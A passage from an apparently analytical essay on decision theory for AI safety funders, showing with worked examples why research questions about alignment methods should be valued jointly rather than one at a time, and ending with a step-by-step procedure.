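| Payoff if it costs 40 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Payoff if it costs 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The figures in bits depend only on the probabilities, so they are superadditive whatever the programme costs. When it costs 25, the payoffs are subadditive, so someone who relied on bits would wrongly conclude that the two questions are complements for this decision. When it costs 60, the payoffs are superadditive too, but the figures in bits are still misleading about the value of each question alone.

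Bits measure an answer's value for one particular decision, in which a forecaster must state a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happens. The answer's value in bits is exactly how much it raises the forecaster's expected score. Every change of belief matters to this forecaster because it changes the best probability to state, but many such changes would not change the choice of a funder with only a few options.

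People with different starting beliefs can get opposite results from the two measures. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe. It is then worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%.

- Someone who puts the risk at 20% will buy the safeguard. A crux that is equally likely to move the risk to 10% or 30% gives this person 0.047 bits, but it is worth nothing, because they would buy the safeguard either way.
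- Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will not buy it. A crux with a 5% chance of raising the risk to 1% gives this person only 0.0012 bits. It is worth 0.4, because it would lead them to buy a safeguard that is then worth 10 − 2 = 8.

The first crux gives almost 40 times as much information as the second but has no value for this choice. McCaslin and colleagues divide the information by each person's initial entropy. That would reverse the ranking, since the first crux resolves about 6% of the person's uncertainty and the second about 11%, but the first crux would still get a positive score.

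A score in bits also doesn't show whether a belief rises or falls. The experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems were keeping many people from voting, travelling or using their money. In the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, the concerned group said they would be less worried after a series of incidents in which AI killed many people or caused great damage. In a reply to a reader, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute explained that the concerned group mostly expected such incidents to make society take the risk more seriously. The two kinds of event could have the same score in bits but support opposite decisions about a safeguard.

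### When cruxes are worth more together in bits

Independent cruxes are never subadditive in bits, as is also true of independent parameters under squared-error loss. To prove this, we can use the fact that information is symmetrical. The number of bits that B gives about U is the same as the number that U gives about B. Write I(U; B) for this number, and I(U; B given A) for the average number of bits that B adds about U for someone who already knows A. Learning A and then B gives

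I(U; A and B) = I(U; A) + I(U; B given A)

The values are therefore subadditive only if I(U; B given A) is less than I(U; B). If A and B are independent, A reveals nothing about B by itself, so everything that someone can learn about B from U and A together comes from learning U after A. This means that

I(U; B given A) = I(B; U and A) ≥ I(B; U)

The last step holds because, on average, A and U together give at least as much information about B as U does alone. So B is worth at least as much once A is known as it is alone.

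If A and B are not independent, the same steps give an exact formula for the interaction value:

interaction value in bits = I(A; B given U) − I(A; B)

The first term is how much the two answers reveal about each other once U is known, and the second is how much they reveal before then. In the example, A and B are independent, so the second term is 0. But if we know that A and B do not both hold, and then learn that A holds, we can infer that B fails. The first term is therefore 0.19, the full surplus.

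Correlation between the conditions can remove this surplus. If A and B still each have probability 0.5, but B has probability 0.8 when A holds, resolving either crux alone gives 0.61 bits about whether both hold. Resolving both gives 0.97 bits, less than the sum of 1.22.

Cruxes can also be signs of the target rather than conditions for it. Suppose U has probability 0.5 and two warning signs are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Once U is known, the signs are independent, so the first term in the formula is 0. But the signs usually agree, so the second term is positive. Each sign gives 0.28 bits alone, but the two give only 0.46 together.

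This explains why Maio and Alexanderian could prove that expected information gain is submodular, even though information about a single event, measured in bits, can be superadditive. In their models, the target is the whole set of unknowns that the readings measure, and the readings are independent of one another once those unknowns are fixed, so each reading is like a warning sign.

The cruxes in the AI studies could be of either kind. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that if METR finds signs of power-seeking, AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems. That correlation alone would lower the interaction value. But if a catastrophe requires both the motive to seek power and the ability to spread, the other term would raise it. The adversarial collaboration did not ask participants how the cruxes were correlated or how they would update on combinations of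 answers, so its results can't show which effect is larger.

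## How would a joint valuation rank AI safety questions?

A joint valuation starts from a choice, whereas the crux studies start from a forecast and look for answers that would change it. Suppose a funder could move money from its current grants to a new method for aligning AI systems. The method is worth 100 if it has time to mature before developers build the systems that need it, it scales (still works on much stronger models), and developers adopt it. If any of these three conditions fails, the method is worth nothing. Moving the money means giving up grants worth 30. The case and its figures are illustrative.

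The funder puts the probability of enough time at 0.5, of scaling at 0.4 and of adoption at 0.5, and treats the conditions as independent. The chance that all three hold is 0.1, so the method is worth 10 on average. That is 20 less than the current grants are worth, so the funder keeps funding them.

| What the funder learns | Chance that all the news is good | Expected gain from then moving the money | Value of learning it |
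|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.5 | −10 | 0 |
| Scaling | 0.4 | −5 | 0 |
| Adoption | 0.5 | −10 | 0 |
| Time and scaling | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Scaling and adoption | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Time and adoption | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.1 | 70 | 7 |

Learning the answer about only one condition has no value, because even a favorable answer would leave the method looking worse than the current grants. Favorable answers about any two conditions would justify moving the money to the method.

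Suppose there is a fourth question, which concerns an unrelated decision and is worth 1 whatever else the funder knows. It ranks first when questions are valued one at a time, since the other three each score 0. But a funder who can afford two questions should fund scaling and one of the other questions about the method, which are worth 4 together, while any pair that includes the unrelated question is worth only 1. A funder who can afford three should fund the three about the method, which are worth 7, since the best three that include the unrelated question are worth 5. The unrelated question is worth funding only if the budget covers one question or all four.

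| Question | Stand-alone value | Last-in value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 3 | 2.08 |
| Scaling | 0 | 4.5 | 2.83 |
| Adoption | 0 | 3 | 2.08 |
| Unrelated question | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scaling scores highest of the three on both joint measures because it is the condition most likely to fail. If each study costs 1 and settles its question, commissioning all three at once gives a net gain of 7 − 3 = 4. Because the costs are equal, the funder should start with the condition most likely to fail, scaling, and stop as soon as any answer is bad. This lowers the average research cost to 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 and raises the net gain to 5.4.

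### Where the three probabilities could come from

Forecasts of the time available differ so much that 0.5 may be nobody's estimate of the chance that the method matures in time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) ran the same model with median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who expects AGI soon might give the method a 10% chance of maturing in time, and someone who expects it late might say 90%. With the other probabilities unchanged, the three answers together are worth 1.4 to the first person and 12.6 to the second. The answer about scaling alone is worth 6 to the second person, because good news about scaling would by itself justify moving the money.

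The time available also depends on policy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and a regulator can delay each milestone by up to 12 months. A method that needs two years from the start of the period would be too late at full speed, but in time if the regulator delayed the final milestone by at least six months. A study of timelines would therefore have to forecast regulation as well as technical progress.

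Two of Gan's assumptions have opposite implications for scaling. The first is that danger rises with capability, because stronger models are more prone to unintended goals and harder to contain. This is a reason to doubt that a method will keep working. The second is that safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later level of capability, which assumes that what researchers learn on weaker models carries over to stronger ones. Both are modelling assumptions rather than measurements, so they cannot justify choosing 0.4 over 0.2 or 0.6.

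Nobody can settle whether the method scales by testing it on the models that matter, because those models do not exist yet. Suppose the best available study gives the right answer 80% of the time, both when the method scales and when it doesn't. Combined with exact answers about time and adoption, the study brings the total value to 4.7, compared with 7 if the answer about scaling were also exact. The study therefore adds 2.2 to the value of the other two answers, about half of what an exact answer would add.

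The forecasting company FutureSearch assessed the prospects of one safety project's work after August 2026. Success meant that a recognised body, such as a government institute or a leading developer, took a costly and documented action because of that work. FutureSearch expected usable prototypes between late 2027 and mid-2028, which left little time, and lowered its estimate slightly because governments and laboratories are usually slow to adopt outside proposals. Developers have made some general commitments to safety. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. But a pledge to fund research does not commit a developer to using any particular method.

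The prototype dates also suggest that adoption depends on time, since developers are more likely to adopt a method if they have longer to try it. Suppose adoption has a probability of 0.7 if there is enough time and 0.3 if there isn't, so its overall probability is still 0.5. All three conditions then hold with probability 0.14. The joint value rises to 9.8, and scaling becomes worth 2 on its own, because the time and adoption conditions now both hold more often. The values are still strongly superadditive.

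### Models that vary several uncertainties together

Researchers have built models of safety funding that combine several uncertainties, though mainly to compare kinds of work or spending plans instead of research questions. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now. The chance of solving either problem rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so an extra unit of work matters less when the total is larger. The value of work on early AI, relative to work on later AI, is the product of three ratios:

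- the probability of early AI divided by the probability of later AI
- the relevance of today's work to early AI divided by its relevance to later AI
- the total resources that later AI will receive divided by those that early AI will receive.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI is worth about three times as much as one on later AI. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, the same medians make work on later AI worth about 50% more than work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion, and suggested that better estimates could be valuable.

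The published estimates show how two of these inputs could matter only in combination. The estimates of the probability ratio run from 0.17 to 1.7, which gives a product between about 2.6 and 25.5 when the other two ratios are at their medians. The estimates of the relevance ratio run from 0.5 to 3, which gives a product between 1.1 and 6.6. The first model therefore favours work on early AI across both ranges. But if both ratios take their lowest values, the product is 0.85 and the ranking reverses. This is only a rough test, because it fixes the remaining inputs at their medians instead of averaging over them.

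Cotton-Barratt also led a project to value AI safety work across many scenarios at once. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, which recommended a grant of $119,670, the project would estimate a joint probability distribution over inputs including when human-level AI would arrive and how "near-sighted" researchers are, meaning how much better they are at finding useful work on problems close at hand. It would study near-sightedness using past predictions of how people would deal with coming challenges. The cost-effectiveness of different work would also depend on what kind of system reached human level and whether a better one soon replaced it. This joint distribution is most of what a funder needs to value groups of questions, though the project's stated aim was to recommend types of safety work.

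Cook and Corlouer vary AGI's arrival date and the difficulty of alignment together, and ask how fast funders should spend. Harder alignment raises the best rate of spending this decade from about 25% of capital a year to about 35% if the median arrival date is 2030, but lowers it if the median is 2040 or 2050. So a funder who learned only that alignment is hard might not know whether to spend faster or slower. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is expected early. The two models differ in many other assumptions, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of including difficulty.

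Cook and Corlouer also come close to valuing an answer to the question of when AGI will arrive. They add a "fire alarm", after which funders know the timing and can spend their remaining money before AGI arrives. An alarm that lets funders spend 10% of their money over six months raises the value of the whole plan by 36%, and one that lets them spend 20% over a year raises it by 56%. The alarm is useful only because the funders have saved some money.

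Gan considers a regulator who must divide computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research before knowing how well safety research works. He compares the result of a fixed division with the best result the regulator could have achieved by choosing from the same options after finding out. The gap shows how much the missing knowledge matters, and in the cases he tests it is small unless safety work also speeds up the development of more capable AI. He also finds that lowering the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% does not change whether the computing power for more safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. The overall level of risk, which the crux studies took as their target, therefore did not affect this choice.

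### Does the result depend on the numbers?

The funder in the illustrative case could easily be wrong about scaling. But if its probability is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and the other figures stay the same, every stand-alone value is still 0, while the joint value ranges from 3.5 to 10.5. The exact probability therefore affects how much research is worth buying, but the separate values are misleading throughout that range.

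The value of the forgone grants matters more.

| Value of forgone grants | Time alone | Scaling alone | Adoption alone | Joint value | Joint value minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 | −7 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the forgone grants are worth only 15, good news about any one condition justifies moving the money. The three answers then overlap, so their separate values add up to slightly more than their joint value. The values become superadditive once the grants are worth more than about 15.4. Doubling the method's payoff to 200 changes this comparison in the same way as halving the value of the grants, except that every figure is twice as large.

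The surplus also disappears when the funder is optimistic about all three conditions. A funder who gives each one a probability of 0.7 would move the money without any research, because the method is then worth 34.3 on average. Each answer is worth 9 alone, and all three together are worth 19.7, less than the sum of 27. Before paying for a bundle, the funder should therefore check how good its current grants are and whether it has been too pessimistic about the method. Both checks may cost less than a study of scaling.

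### When no single probability is defensible

The funder could keep every probability that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) works with a credal set, a set of probability distributions compatible with the evidence. He calculates the value of information under each distribution and compares the lowest and highest results with the threshold at which research becomes worthwhile. Every distribution supports the research if both results are above the threshold, and none does if both are below it. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on a choice of distribution that the evidence cannot settle.

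If the probability of scaling is between 0.2 and 0.6, the funder's joint value is between 3.5 and 10.5. At a price of 1 per study, buying all three at once costs 3 and is worthwhile throughout that range. At 2 per study, it is worthwhile only if the probability of scaling is above about 0.34, and at 4 per study it is worthwhile nowhere in that range.

Iskandar's main example compares two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy. Under his reference assumptions, perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. He then allows three views of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality, which combine into 12 distributions, along with any mixture of those 12. The value then ranges from £84 to £514, and the preferred treatment depends on which distribution is used. If research had to be worth £250 per patient, the reference figure would clearly favour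 doing it, but the full range would leave the decision open because it includes values above and below £250.

None of the 12 distributions alone gives a value above £349. The highest value comes from a mixture at which the two treatments are equally good, so an analyst who examined only the 12 would have missed it. The funder's highest value can also lie between the extremes. Suppose the forgone grants are worth 15 and the probability of scaling is between 0.2 and 0.9. Learning about scaling alone is worth 2 at a probability of 0.2 and 1.5 at 0.9, but 6 at 0.6, because the funder is then indifferent about moving the money. If the study costs 3, an analyst who checked only the two ends would wrongly conclude that no probability in the range could justify it. Iskandar proves that the highest value is at one of the extreme distributions if, before any research, the same option is best throughout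 the set. The original case meets this condition, since the funder keeps its current grants whether scaling has a probability of 0.2 or 0.6.

A funder with a range of values still needs a rule for making decisions. A cautious funder might judge each plan by its worst expected payoff across the set. Keeping the current grants guarantees a gain of 0, and learning all three answers before choosing guarantees an expected gain of 3.5, so the research is worth 3.5 by this rule. Here that equals the lowest value in the range, but Iskandar shows that the rule can also give a value above the highest. In his example, one option gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, a second option does the reverse, and the evidence doesn't indicate which state is more likely. Perfect information is worth at most 1 under any single probability, but it is worth 2 under the cautious rule because it raises the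 best guaranteed payoff from −1 to 1. Letting the chooser toss a coin between the options would remove this excess.

### Conditions that nobody has listed

The calculations assume that the funder has thought of everything the method needs, but there may be an obstacle that nobody has imagined, a problem known as unawareness. Let q be the probability that nothing else gets in the way if the three listed conditions hold. A funder who moves the money after three good answers then gains 100q − 30 on average, and the research is worth a tenth of that. When q is 0.5, the research is worth 2 instead of 7. When q is 0.2, a funder who overlooks the problem loses 1 on average by acting on the answers.

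The funder does not need an exact figure for q. Commissioning all three studies at once for 3 is worthwhile if q is above 0.6. If the funder studies scaling first and stops at any bad answer, q only has to be above 0.46, so it is enough that unlisted obstacles are more likely to be absent than present. People familiar with similar projects might be able to judge that from experience. If they think nothing justifies that judgment, the range for q includes values above and below 0.46. By Iskandar's test, the case for the research then depends on an assumption that the evidence does not support.

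Unlisted possibilities can also help, and they can change the ranking of the listed questions as well as their total value. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a government will require developers to use the method if they don't adopt it voluntarily. Learning about time and scaling is then worth 8, and learning whether developers will adopt the method voluntarily adds nothing, because the chance of a legal requirement is high enough to justify moving the money even if they won't.

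People notice some possibilities more easily than others, so the funder cannot safely assume that the ones it has missed resemble those on its list or cancel out. It can ask people who expect the method to fail to explain why, and ask others how it might succeed without one of the listed conditions. Another candidate for the list, based on Gan's model, is whether the method would also speed up work on more capable AI. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue for research on overall strategy for a related reason. Information is more useful to people with a clear plan, they argue, because without one they may not see how a new finding should affect what they do. Their rule of thumb is to do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information. The funder's first task is strategy research of this kind, because it cannot value the three answers until it sees that the method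 needs all three conditions.

### Answers that arrive late or go unused

An answer that arrives after a choice has no value for that choice, and when answers are complementary, one late answer also reduces the value of the others. If the study of scaling misses the deadline, the answers about time and adoption are worth only 2.5. If each of the three studies independently has an 80% chance of finishing in time, all three do so 51% of the time. The expected value of the plan then falls by 30%, from 7 to 4.9, compared with a 20% loss for the unrelated question. The figures are the same if every study finishes but the funder's board has a 20% chance of disregarding each one.

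Studying the questions in sequence can also use up time that the method needs to mature. Suppose the delay reduces the method's chance of maturing from 0.5 to 0.4, while studying all three questions at once would cause no delay. The net gain from working in sequence then falls from 5.4 to about 4.0, almost exactly what the funder would gain from commissioning all three studies at once. If the delay were any longer, the funder should commission them together.

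A funder can also act too readily on an answer. Suppose the funder's board has promised to move the money if a study finds that there is enough time. Good news about time alone still leaves an expected loss of 10, so the study is worth −5 even if it is free. Iskandar proves a related result for someone who judges plans by their worst expected payoff. Information can never have a negative value for that person if they remain free to take the same action whatever they learn, but it can if they must let the answer determine what they do. The board should therefore promise to respond to a combination of answers, such as good news about both time and scaling, and stay free to ignore a single one.

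The best type of safety work may change as the answers arrive. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives two examples. Detailed plans for using techniques that are ready now look most valuable if advanced AI arrives soon, while building up AI safety research in China looks more valuable if it arrives later. A funder who can choose between such projects may find an answer about when advanced AI will arrive useful on its own. That answer is worth nothing alone in the illustrative case, partly because the funder has only one alternative to its current grants.

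### Can any question be made valuable by pairing it?

Joint valuation can't justify every pet project if it's based on a decision that a funder actually faces. A researcher who was free to invent the decision could always defend a question that is worth nothing alone by saying that its value will appear once other answers are in, because *Informational Substitutes* proved that some decision problem can produce almost any pattern of values. But for the funder's actual decision, finding out whether the funder's office has an even number of windows would add 0 to every group in the table, because the answer has no bearing on time, scaling, adoption or the method's payoff.

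A question can belong to a real bundle and still not be worth studying. Each additional condition the method needs makes success less likely and requires another study. Suppose each extra condition has a 0.5 probability of holding and costs 1 to study, while the payoff stays at 100.

| Conditions that must all hold | Joint value | Net gain, all studied at once | Net gain, studied in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
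| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.75 | −3.25 | 0 |

Someone who defends a question by naming four others that must also turn out well has therefore made a case against studying any of them. The defender should have to name the choice, the other questions in the bundle, and the combination of answers that would change the choice. The funder can then calculate the probability of that combination and the gain from it. The funder can also check the question's last-in value, which is 4.5 for scaling.

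### Questions that inform several decisions

The same answer may be useful to more than one decision-maker. Suppose a second funder, whose current grants are worth only 15, is considering the same method for a separate programme that would also be worth 100 if the three conditions hold. Neither funder's choice affects the other's payoff, so an answer's combined value is the sum of its values to each funder.

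| | Time | Scaling | Adoption | All three | Joint value minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder giving up 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Funder giving up 15 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 6.5 |

The second funder's choice gives each question a stand-alone value, and all three now rank above the unrelated question. The surplus from learning all three answers together also adds up across the decisions, and it falls slightly here because the answers overlap for the second funder.

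By De Lara's theorem, adding a separate decision like this is the only sure way to make every source of information more valuable. The proof uses the best expected payoff as a function of beliefs. Suppose the first funder already knows that time and adoption are favourable, and let p be the probability of scaling. The best expected payoff is 0 until p reaches 0.3 and then rises along the line 100p − 30. A separate decision adds its own convex curve to this one, so it never makes information less valuable. Conversely, if one decision makes every source of information more valuable than another decision does, the first decision's curve minus the second's must be convex. Any convex curve is the maximum of a set of straight lines, and each line can serve as the payoff of an option. The difference is therefore the best-payoff curve of a further decision, which is the separate decision in the theorem.

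Adding an option to the same decision has no such guarantee. Suppose the first funder finds another project that is sure to gain 20 more than its current grants. Learning all three answers is now worth 5 instead of 7, because acting on three good answers gains only 50 more than the new project. The difference between the new curve and the old one stays at 20 until p reaches 0.3 and then falls, so it cannot be convex.

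A joint valuation favours questions that matter to many separate decisions, such as how much time remains, over equally expensive questions about a single method. But the funder should count only decisions that someone will actually make using the answer. It should also check that these decisions do not draw on the same budget, because if they do, the answer's values for each decision cannot simply be added together.

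### A procedure for funders

A funder could apply all of this to its own list of questions as follows.

1. **Start with a choice.** Write down the options, the date of the decision and what the funder would do without research. Include the value of whatever it would give up, since this has a large effect on the result.
2. **List what would have to be true for each alternative to be better.** Ask both supporters and critics of the alternative, and include the chance that something unlisted gets in the way or makes a condition unnecessary.
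3. **Estimate the probabilities and payoffs.** Ask how likely each condition is if the others hold, so that the estimates reflect any dependence between them. Give a range where the evidence doesn't support a single figure.
4. **Calculate the value of learning everything.** If it is below the cost of the cheapest study, stop.
5. **Value every affordable group.** Ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations, few enough for a spreadsheet to calculate the value of any group exactly. Don't drop a question because it is worth 0 alone. For a longer list, value natural bundles first and then look for other combinations.
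6. **Allow for imperfect studies.** Reduce the values for answers that could be wrong, late or ignored. Ask the people who will make the decision which combinations of answers would change their minds, and get their agreement before commissioning the studies.
7. **Add the value to other decisions.** If other funders would use the answers, share the costs or make each contribution conditional on the rest.
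8. **Repeat the calculation across the ranges.** Check values in the middle as well as at the ends, especially where the best current choice changes. If the preferred group changes too, find out which estimate is responsible and whether it would be cheap to improve.
9. **Buy the group with the highest value after costs, in stages if there is time.** When all the conditions must hold, begin with the study that has the lowest cost relative to its chance of finding a failure. Recalculate after each answer, and stop when the remaining studies would cost more than they are worth.
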